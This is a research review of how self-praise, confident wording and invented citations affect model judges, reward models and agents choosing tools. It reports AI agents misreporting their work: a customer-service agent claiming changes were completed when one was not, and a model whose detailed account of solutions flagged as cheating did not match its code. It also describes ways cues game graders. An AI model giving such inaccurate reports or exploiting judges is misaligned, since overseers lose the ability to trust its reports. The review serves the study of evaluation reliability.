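Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. The accuracy loss seems to come from the warmth and not from a general loss of ability, although the warm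 and cold responses may have differed in other ways.

When a user can't tell whether the original or the warm version wrote an answer, a warm tone should slightly lower their confidence in it, although a caring tone would normally raise it. The tone suggests that the answer came from the warm version, which makes more mistakes.

The study gives a reason not to treat expressed care as a sign of quality without separate evidence. Its findings don't extend to every warm chatbot, however. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect, and a developer could try to train for warmth and accuracy together. The study also doesn't show that a single model's warmer answers are worse than its cooler ones.

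### When a report deserves more credit

Some self-descriptions deserve more trust than these results might suggest, and some of the evidence for this is in the same data. In the reviews Smyth and colleagues studied, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents were therefore about 46 times as likely to name the defect if they had read the relevant lines (a likelihood ratio of about 46). A judge who thought it 50% likely that an agent had read those lines should raise that to about 98% when the agent names the defect. The claim "I reviewed every file" had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9.

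An agent's description of a defect in a file is a statement about the file rather than the agent, but it supports the agent's claim to have read the file. Someone checking that claim can look in the report for details the agent could hardly have known otherwise. The judge has to know that the defect is real, since an agent could invent one.

Admissions deserve more trust than boasts. An agent whose judge rewards complete work gains nothing by falsely saying it skipped something, so "I did not open the last six files" is more believable than "I opened every file", even when neither comes with proof. The user also learns from the admission which files still need a review.

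Detail is a weaker reason to trust an agent's report when nobody checks it, because the agent can write "I ran 12 tests and 11 passed" as easily as "this is excellent work". The detailed sentence is informative if agents that ran no tests seldom write it, which is more likely where someone checks the logs often enough for false reports to count against the agent.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes being misled by Claude Fable 5.2's detailed report on its own work. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's account led peralice to suspect at first that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings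 very tentative, but the false reports in these cases were specific, and anyone with the code could have checked them.

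## Do model judges score an answer higher when it vouches for itself?

Some model judges do, and the effect can be large when the claim is just that the work is correct. But few studies have added such claims to finished answers. The closest one put "correct code" at the top of computer programs, and its judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. Another added claims of care and clarity to faulty mathematics. Most of the remaining evidence is about assertiveness and cited authority rather than self-praise.

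### Calling a program correct

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages from submissions to a programming contest. They deleted all the comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does, then made a copy of each program with the comment "correct code" at the top. Six model judges read the task and the program, without test cases or a reference solution, and decided whether the program was correct.

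The comment is a bare competence claim because it praises the program without giving a reason. The table shows results for four of the judges, without and with the comment, averaged over four of the languages. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for incorrect ones.

| Judge | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
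| GPT-4o | 86.2% → 92.6% | 39.6% → 51.2% | 46.5 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3% → 87.8% | 34.0% → 44.0% | 45.3 → 43.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% → 81.6% | 20.6% → 37.1% | 44.0 → 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% → 79.9% | 21.3% → 44.5% | 30.6 → 35.4 |

The comment mostly made the judges more lenient. False acceptances rose by 10 to 23 percentage points, but the judges also accepted more of the correct programs, so most remained about as good at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama improved, because it had been rejecting nearly half of the correct programs.

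Leniency still matters when one system praises its work and another doesn't. If half of each system's programs were right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass about 43% of the programs from the system that adds no comment and 59% of those from the one that writes "correct code".

Moon and colleagues did not test a neutral comment, so some of the change could come from adding any comment. This is unlikely, because a comment implying that an expert had written the code changed these four judges' false-acceptance rates by about 2 points or less on average, and not always upward. The small effect also suggests that praising the author does less than praising the work. It would be reasonable to give praise of the author less weight, since experts write faulty programs too, but "correct code" deserved no more weight in this experiment, because it appeared on right and wrong programs alike.

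When the comment suggested that the author was new to coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 12 percentage points fewer of the correct programs and 6 points fewer of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o accepted about 6 points fewer of each. Claiming expertise did little or nothing to make either judge accept more programs.

Other irrelevant features also affected the judges. Replacing the variable names with random strings of 24 letters raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false acceptances by 8 to 13 points, depending on the language. So the result for "correct code" may be due as much to these judges' weak ability to check programs as to self-praise.

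Asking the judge to check more carefully helped only partly. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs, the comment raised false acceptances by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But the new instructions also made the judge stricter overall, and it accepted 63.8% of correct programs that lacked the comment, down from 79.7%.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges for software engineering, includes a similar test in which both sides have identical code and one also has a long self-justifying note. The audit treats this as a test of verbosity, but a preference for the side with the note could come from either the note's length or its claims.

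### Claims of care and clarity in mathematics

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive language raises the scores of faulty mathematics solutions. GPT-4o wrote deliberately faulty solutions for up to 540 problems from six collections, and 14 model judges scored them from 0 to 5 with and without an added persuasive sentence.

Two of the seven techniques were statements about the author. "Reciprocity" combined self-praise with a request, claiming care, effort or clarity and asking for a fair evaluation in return. "Pity" was closer to the opposite, admitting weaknesses and pleading difficult circumstances. The table covers 24 combinations of judge and problem collection, using the four judges that Hwang and colleagues report in most detail. The last column averages the change in score over all 24, including those where the score fell.

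| Technique | Subject of the added sentence | Combinations with a higher score | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The author's care and clarity | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Consistency | The judge's past verdicts | 22 of 24 | +3.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role | 20 of 24 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 of 24 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's ability | 16 of 24 | +0.4% |
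| Majority | Other people's opinion | 11 of 24 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author's difficulties | 7 of 24 | −1.0% |

Claims of care raised scores more reliably than any other technique, but the increases were small. The faulty solutions typically scored around 3.5 out of 5 without these claims, so a rise of 2.2% is less than a tenth of a mark. Across all 14 judges, the average rise was about 1.5%, and two judges (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B) gave lower scores on average. Such a small effect would rarely turn a fail into a pass, though it could still matter in training.

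The experiment had no neutral sentence either. The judges had instructions to consider clarity and completeness as well as correctness, so a sentence about clarity was about something they were supposed to grade. Because every solution was faulty, the results can't show whether correct solutions would have gained as much.

Hwang and colleagues also told a judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, and report that this did not work against reciprocity. But they tested this with Qwen2.5 14B on a set of problems where reciprocity had raised the average score by only 0.5%, so there was almost nothing to correct. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding reciprocity to one solution in each pair raised its win rate from 36% to 40.5%, which could easily be chance with so few problems.

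### Confident wording and invented citations

Larger tests of model judges have mostly used cues that don't describe the author or the answer. For example, in *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) added made-up book references to answers. They also tested whether scores change when the judge knows that an answer is a refined version of an earlier one. That is nearly a self-description, but the experimenters supplied the information, and a judge that also sees the earlier version may have good reason to score the new one differently.

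Zhou and colleagues built a broader test, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. Seven of its 12 biases concern the surface of an answer: length, cited authority, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. The other five concern majority opinion, a phrase suggesting second thoughts, the order of the answers, mentions of gender, and mentions of race.

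Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote 500 pairs of answers for assertiveness and 500 for authority, adding the cue to the worse answer and weakening or removing it in the better one. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, which left 351 for assertiveness and 380 for authority. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs covering all seven surface biases and found that the cue was present in 95% and that the better answer was still better in 97%.

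The filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, but it also removes pairs in which the cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those pairs may be the most likely to fool other strong judges, so the benchmark may understate those judges' bias.

It measures the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the rewriting. The table gives this share for 12 of the 18 judges.

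| Judge | Type | Assertiveness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | General model | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | General model | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| Selene 1 Mini | Trained to judge | 43.8% | 21.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained to judge | 45.5% | 42.4% |
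| Prometheus 7B v2 | Trained to judge | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 21.6% | 6.6% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | Reward model | 28.1% | 12.4% |

The strongest general models did far better than the small models trained specifically as judges. Some of their remaining errors may not be bias, because the measure counts only changes from right to wrong. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence that the cues pulled it toward the worse answers. Zhou and colleagues don't report wrong-to-right changes for each bias, so the 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be mostly random variation.

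*The Judge Can Debias Itself* used newer judges and found a different pattern. It used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. In 500 pairs of answers, the wrong one was given a confident tone, and in another 500 it was given an invented citation. The judge had to pick the correct answer from each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

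| Judge | Correct on confidence pairs | Correct on authority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

A confident tone hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6, but it chose the wrong answer about one time in five when faced with invented citations. Gemma did no better than guessing. In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, assertiveness misled 17 of the 18 judges more often than authority did.

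Hard questions are unlikely to explain the low authority scores, because both sets of pairs came from TruthfulQA. But the study doesn't report how the judges did on unaltered pairs, so we can't tell exactly how many errors the rewriting caused. The form of the answers is a more likely explanation. TruthfulQA answers are short, and the rewriting instructions were to include one or two fake citations in an answer of two to four sentences, so the citation could make up much of the text. A single reference would presumably have less effect in a long chatbot response.

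Besides adding citations, the rewriting made the correct answer casual and hesitant in some authority pairs. One correct answer, about vaccines and autism, ends "not totally sure though". The judge then had to choose between a false statement with a source and a true statement from someone who sounded unsure. Expressions of doubt can considerably lower a judge's opinion of an answer, so the 78.8% doesn't measure the effect of citations alone.

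The gap between the two sets is still relevant to self-praise. An invented study looks like evidence, while "it is an indisputable fact" only adds emphasis. If recent judges can discount emphasis but not apparent evidence, they may also ignore "this is an excellent plan" more easily than "I checked each step against current guidelines".

### Why a warning worked better than a second look

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested two remedies. The first described the bias in the judge's instructions before it chose. The second let the judge choose, then asked it to analyse whether the bias had influenced its choice and to decide again. The two worked about equally well on the confidence pairs, but the first worked better on the authority pairs for all three judges.

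| Judge | Authority pairs, ordinary instructions | With a warning | After reviewing its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 authority pairs wrong. The review corrected only 28 of these mistakes, but it changed no right choices to wrong ones. The warning corrected 62 and, judging by the overall accuracy, changed about three right choices to wrong ones.

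It did so because the review was about the judge's motive rather than the answer. One question was about the link between vaccines and autism that Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper had supposedly confirmed. Claude had chosen the answer that said the paper documented such a link. In its review, it recognised that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still concluded that its choice was unbiased, because that answer addressed the question more directly and so could have won on relevance. This failure was typical, and the review instructions made it more likely by telling the judge to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases.

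Without mentioning motive, the warning told the judge in advance that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer may be right even if it sounds casual or unsure. This covered both changes made in the rewriting. The ordinary instructions already told the judge to avoid "any potential bias", but that general appeal to fairness was not enough.

Naming authority bias in the review instructions also raised Claude's accuracy on the authority pairs, from 80.8% when it checked for systematic bias in general to 84.4%. Listing seven possible biases worked as well as naming the right one. Someone worried about self-praise could therefore add it to a list of features to discount, although the study did not test this.

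A high score with the warning may still overstate how well the judge assessed the answers. The invented citation was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. A fairer test would also include right answers with citations. Similarly, if self-praise such as "I checked this" appeared only in wrong answers, a judge could do well by marking down every answer that contained it, but that judge would treat honest reports unfairly.

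### Training a judge to resist such cues

Zhou and colleagues retrained the judge instead. For surface biases, they had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed the cue. They trained a model judge first on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They trained reward models to score the good answer above both the original bad answer and the new ones.

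The training made the judges much harder to mislead. A Qwen2.5-7B judge's rate of newly wrong choices fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the additional answers lowered it only to 20.7%. Two reward models trained with the additional answers had rates of 12.2% and 9.3%, compared with 33.3% and 31.2% after ordinary training. These rates combine all the biases that apply to each judge, so they don't show how much the training helped against assertiveness or authority in particular.

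Before training, misleading cues lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, it was more accurate on the pairs with the cues (77.4%) than on the same pairs without them (72.1%). The two retrained reward models also did better with the cues. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both versions, so the judges may have learned to count the cues against an answer. This would be easy to learn because the surface cues in the new training answers always marked a bad one. Another possible reason is the filter, which kept the rewritten pairs that another strong model could judge correctly.

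The effect on general judging ability was mixed. The retrained Qwen judge scored 49.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, while the version trained without the additional answers scored 53.4%. Differences on other tests were mostly smaller. Raising the share of bias training further did not steadily improve resistance to bias, and it made the judge worse on several general tests.

### Reward models and stated confidence

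In 2024, Leng and colleagues reported that reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. A statement such as "I am 95% sure of this" is a borderline case of self-description.

JudgeBiasBench tests the effect of confident wording rather than explicit statements of confidence. All seven reward models changed some correct preferences when the worse answer sounded confident, at rates from 6.3% to 28.1%. The spread suggests that developers can reduce this bias considerably. Skywork's older reward model had a rate of 21.6%, while its successor, built on a Llama model of the same size, had a rate of 6.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer series' robustness to larger and better-curated preference data, which is plausible, although the two models may differ in other ways.

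Counting changed preferences misses part of the effect. A reward model might score the better answer 5 points higher before the rewriting and 2 points higher afterward, which narrows the gap without changing the preference. In every reward model tested, the average gap between the two answers' scores shrank when the cues were present. Averaged over nine biases, it fell from 8.23 to 5.76 for the older Skywork model and from 9.15 to 8.54 for the newer one. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a narrower gap can change what the trained model learns even when the preference stays the same.

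A warning is of little use here because this kind of reward model can't be given instructions on how to judge. Fixing the problem requires changing its training data or correcting its scores.

### Judges that mark the cue down

One set of results in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored single answers from 1 to 10. The paper compared scores for clean answers to 50 questions with scores for versions containing one of 11 features, such as extra length, emotional tone or a reference to an authority. Almost all the altered versions scored lower on average.

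The average score GPT-4o gave fell from 9.12 to 3.94 when answers included references to authority, about the same drop as for answers containing factual errors. Gao and colleagues describe the references as incorrect or irrelevant, so the judge may have been right to treat them as faults, since a false reference makes an answer worse for a reader who might rely on it.

The design also made an increase hard to detect, because Gao and colleagues started with the 50 questions whose answers had scored highest, usually 9 or 10. They also say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94 from a GPT-4o judge, unless the two rounds of judging used different instructions. The results show that a judge can penalise a suspicious cue, but they are weak evidence that judges in general have stopped rewarding such cues.

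### Which judges, cues and tasks show an effect

Judges probably rely more on what an answer says about itself when they can't check the answer well. In the programming results, the comment most affected Llama 3.1 70B, the worst of the four judges at telling right programs from wrong ones, and least affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best two. Four judges are too few to establish the pattern, but this explanation would also account for why a confident tone had so little effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which could nearly always identify the correct answer in those pairs.

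Newer general models seem to resist bare assertions better than older or specialised ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report an extreme case in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where a small, older mathematics verifier often accepts a bare claim of correctness in place of an answer, while two Qwen judges from 2026 almost never do. But rejecting a claim with no answer attached is easier than spotting an error in a plausible program, so the Qwen judges might still be swayed by a "correct code" comment. Larger models also aren't always more resistant. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was more susceptible to persuasion than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

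Among explicit self-descriptions, the evidence of an effect on scores is strongest for claims that a particular piece of work is correct. Claims of carefulness had a small effect on mathematics marks, and claims of expertise had little effect on judgements of code. None of these studies tested a promise of honesty or a statement of concern for the user. The most useful next experiment would repeat the programming test with current judges, add a neutral comment as a control, and let some of the judges run the code.

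## Do AI agents prefer tools whose descriptions praise them?

They generally do when the tools are otherwise alike, and some small models do so even when the praised tool can't do the job.

An agent that needs to send an email or look up a forecast calls a *tool*, a separate program that does one job. Agents often find tools in a registry, a public directory where each provider writes the listing for its own tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) describes a first step in which software shortlists tools relevant to the request. The model then reads their listings, which give each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, but it doesn't see the program itself.

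An experimenter can isolate the effect of self-praise by offering an agent two listings for effectively the same tool and adding praise to only one. If the experimenter also swaps the order of the listings, an agent that ignores praise should pick each tool about half the time. The praise is written by a provider rather than an AI system, so these experiments show how models respond to self-praise regardless of who wrote it.

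### One added sentence

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, took test cases that each had a request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool with the same inputs and an edited description, and ran each case with the tools in both orders. The most effective single edit was a sentence stating that the tool was the best for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. With that sentence, GPT-4.1 chose the edited tool up to seven times as often.

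The first half of the sentence is a claim of competence, but the second half is an instruction. A model trained to follow instructions might follow the second half regardless of the first, so the sevenfold difference can't be attributed entirely to praise.

Saying that the tool was "actively maintained" also had a strong effect, especially on proprietary models, and mentioning a company such as Google had a smaller one. When several edits were combined, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits against each other in 17 models. The assertive sentence and the combined edit did best overall. Larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible.

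### Praise compared with checkable claims

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) separated praise from instructions and information. The main experiment had 22,040 trials with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received one request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. The praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do, and neutral filler kept the descriptions about equally long. Wang fixed the hypotheses in advance and reserved three of the 14 applications for a final check.

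The table shows how many percentage points each addition added to the tool's share of choices. The rival listing had no such addition.

| Addition to the listing | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
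| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Using all four kinds together raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. But only the superlative is plain self-praise, since the popularity and authority sentences rely on other people's opinions.

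A single superlative did about as well as the specification at getting a tool chosen. This is somewhat reasonable, because the agent can't check either one before calling the tool. But a false figure is easier to expose afterwards than false praise, which is some reason to trust specifications more, and the models' choices didn't reflect this. Wang never compared a praised tool directly with one that had a specification, so we don't know which the models would choose.

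In the three reserved applications, all four kinds of praise together added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. The superlative alone added 17 for nano and 23 for mini, but neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. This part of the study could reliably detect only effects of at least about 22 points for nano and 26 for mini, so the effect of a superlative alone is less certain, but far from refuted. Wang also calls the main results provisional because two raters have yet to confirm that the praise makes no checkable claims.

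An earlier, exploratory set of about 15,500 trials covered more models. Given a neutral description and a sales-heavy one of the same tool, DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy one about 95% of the time, o4-mini 92%, GPT-5.4-mini 82%, GPT-5.4-nano 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. These figures probably overstate the effect of praise, because the sales text was longer and included words like "fastest", and Wang had picked applications where earlier runs showed large effects. Claude didn't respond to any single kind of praise, and it chose pure praise over a well-organised description only 41% of the time.

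Adding invented statistics and endorsements to the praise did not, on average, make the models choose the tool more often. However, three of the four models in that test already chose the praised tool almost every time, so there was little room for an increase.

### The effect of list order

With two identical listings, nano and mini each picked the first one about 86% of the time. Wang reports this as a 72-point gap between the first and second positions, which isn't directly comparable to the 43-point effect of praise. Measured from an even split, being first adds about 36 points.

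Praise could outweigh the disadvantage of being listed second. Nano chose the second tool 29% of the time when its description had no praise and 98% of the time with all four kinds of praise. For mini, the share rose from 8% to 82%.

In Wang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that the same model always picked the first of two tools for placing orders when the tools differed only in a name or description. So the direction of the position bias seems to depend on the task or the set-up as well as on the model. The seven models in *BiasBusters* either favored tools listed earlier or fixed on one provider among equivalent tools.

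### When the praised tool can't do the job

The user loses nothing when an agent chooses the praised one of two equally good tools. Wang therefore also added all four kinds of praise to tools whose listings stated a limitation that made them unsuitable for the request.

Some tools covered only certain regions or languages. For example, one request was for the weather in Nairobi, and the praised tool covered only the United States. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the necessary region or language, with or without praise, in eight such applications for nano and one for mini.

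Praise had a different effect when a tool was unsuitable because its numeric limit was too low. In the four main applications of this kind, praise raised how often nano chose the unsuitable tool from 16% to 51%. For mini, which was tested on two of them, the rate rose from 0% to 21%. The table breaks down these results and includes two of the reserved applications, code execution and data analysis.

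| Task | Limit of praised tool | Limit of rival | Nano's choice of praised tool, without → with praise | Mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
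| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% | not tested |
| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

Mini made this mistake only in web search, where the shortfall was fairly small and getting five results is arguably a poor outcome rather than a failure. Nano did worst with files, but it picked the wrong tool half the time even without praise, so it may not have been comparing the sizes. Wang suggests that praise misleads most when the comparison takes extra work, such as converting megabytes to gigabytes. Six applications are too few to establish that, and nano sometimes sent a newsletter for 120 people to a tool with a limit of three, even though comparing those numbers requires no conversion.

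Wang chose the split between coverage and numeric limits after seeing the data. These trials also lacked the neutral filler, so the listings with praise were longer than those without it, and length may explain part of the effect.

Praise increased nano's acceptance of a tool that requested unnecessary access to personal data by only about 3 points, and didn't increase mini's. But the task requests in that test stated explicitly that no personal data was needed, whereas the newsletter request didn't mention recipient limits.

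Li and colleagues got a similar result with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one email tool could do that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool's main address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time. An explicit requirement therefore usually determines which tool a model chooses, but a superficial feature of the listing can still interfere, even if it isn't praise.

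### Warnings and labels

In exploratory experiments, Wang used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the request, to warn the agent that some tools were commercial partners. Claude then chose the tool with the sales-heavy description 12 points less often, but the other four models showed no detectable change. This warning did not mention praise, whereas the one that helped judges grade answers had named the misleading features.

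A "Sponsored" label on the listing itself had a larger effect, cutting the tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four models and by 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Every model except Claude still chose the sales-heavy tool more than half the time. This test used only three consumer applications, and some of the reductions become uncertain after allowing for differences between applications.

### Changing the registry

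Since neither measure worked for every model, Wang argues that registries should change what agents see. A further 3,360 trials tested listings with separate fields. In the email example, the fields were the tool's function, its recipient limit, and the provider's sales text. The table shows how often nano chose the capable tool in the four main applications with numeric limits.

| Format | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool |
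|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields | 88% | 75% |

Without praise, the fields made little difference to nano because it could usually compare the limits in prose. With praise, the fields recovered 26 of the 35 points nano had lost. Only removing the praise helped mini, which chose the capable tool 89% of the time in prose with praise, 87% in fields with praise and 100% in fields without praise. Even with fields, nano still chose the wrong file tool in 30% of trials.

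Wang recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in fields, hide sales text from agents while they choose, and randomise the order of listings. Nobody has tested all three together in a working registry. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that the fields would also need standard names. In their two-tool test, renaming an email tool's "to" parameter "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, although renaming it "receiver" left the share close to half in most models.

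Providers have little reason to give up praise while their competitors keep using it. Wang estimates that the four kinds of praise together multiply a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with nano. If two providers both use praise, each gets half the traffic. If one stops, its share falls to 1/24, so it loses about 92% of its traffic and saves only the effort of writing a few sentences. When every provider uses praise, they split the traffic evenly, as they would if none did, and the agent can't use the praise to choose between their tools.

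Even with praise removed, providers could exaggerate their figures instead. A registry would have to check, for example, that a tool with a stated limit of 500 recipients can reach that many, and Wang did not test this. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes having accredited outside bodies sign important claims, which the listing keeps separate from the provider's own statements. Faghih and colleagues suggest relying on records of tools' past performance.

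### How similar is this to grading answers?

An agent choosing between tools has much less information than a judge grading an answer, because the agent can't see what a tool does before calling it. When two tools' descriptions are otherwise equivalent, praise may be the only difference between them.

The forced choice also magnifies small preferences. Wang set the two models to respond with as little randomness as possible, so an agent that only slightly preferred the praised tool would choose it nearly every time. The 43-point rise in choices could therefore reflect a difference that would barely show in a score out of 10. Model judges face a similar choice when they compare two nearly equal answers, so self-praise may well matter more in comparisons than when judges score answers one at a time.

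The trials with unsuitable tools are closer to grading, because the listing contained the information needed to reject the tool. Praise had no effect when that information was easy to use, but it had a large effect on the weaker model when it was not. This fits the results on computer programs, where praise most affected the judge that was worst at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

Agents also choose other agents based on their descriptions. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a provider publishes an "agent card" that describes its agent's skills, and another agent can read the card when deciding whether to delegate a task to it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists exaggerated claims such as "industry-leading" among the ways to manipulate this choice through the card. A digital signature can prove who published the card, but not that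 its claims are true.

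## Do agents' reports of finished work sway the models that check them?

In the best-controlled test, agents' ordinary closing messages had no detectable effect on judges who could read the finished work. But some judges have accepted failed work after an experimenter replaced the agent's admission of failure with a claim of success. Agents' written reasoning has also misled other judges.

### What a checker can see

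In a test case from *GAUGE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, a simulated customer asked an online shop to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck version. The agent reported that both modifications had been "completed successfully", but one order never changed. Two automatic satisfaction scores for the conversation were 7 out of 7, while a human panel gave it 5.5.

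Someone checking this agent's work could look at up to four things:

- the closing message, which in this case contained the false completion claim
- the agent's reasoning, meaning the notes it writes to itself between steps
- its actions, meaning its calls to the shop's software and the results (12 of its 13 calls were correct)
- the final state of the orders, or for a coding agent, the edited files

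The closing message and the reasoning are the agent's own account of its work, but its actions and the final state don't depend on how it describes them.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on what it sees. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk and inserted 300 faults into correct runs, one at a time. Of these faults, 200 left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. A small Qwen model that read only the request and the reply could not tell these faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

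The judge was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the end of the reply. The judge flagged one promise in all 8 of its runs, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. These were promises to a customer rather than self-descriptions, but a judge that misses them could also miss a false claim that work is finished, even when it can see the work.

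### A randomised test of closing messages

Li tested closing messages on coding agents. Each agent received a bug report from an open-source Python project and produced a patch (a set of edits to the code). The project's own tests determined whether the patch fixed the bug. The experiment paired 21 agent configurations with 100 bug reports, for 2,100 combinations. The configurations shared one simple framework but differed in such things as the underlying model.

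Three judges assessed each patch in three versions, in random order:

1. the patch alone
2. the patch with the agent's own closing message
3. the patch with a closing message that the same agent had written about a different bug

The judge always saw the bug report and the whole patch, but it couldn't run any code. The table shows changes in acceptance rates, in percentage points, compared with the patch alone.

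| Judge | Wrong patches, own message | 95% interval | Wrong patches, unrelated message | Right patches, own message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.73 | −0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.12 | −0.39 |

Li had predicted that the agent's own message would raise false acceptance, but it didn't detectably do so for any of the three judges, and two of the three estimates went the other way. The unrelated messages had no clear effect either, so the judges didn't respond to the mere presence of a report. An outage cut off a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, partway through. Its partial results show a change of +0.69 points, with an interval from about −4 to +5.

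Each judge saw about 820 wrong patches, enough to make this result informative. The highest upper bound of the three main intervals is 3.5 points, whereas adding "correct code" to programs raised false acceptance by 10 to 23 points in Moon and colleagues' experiment.

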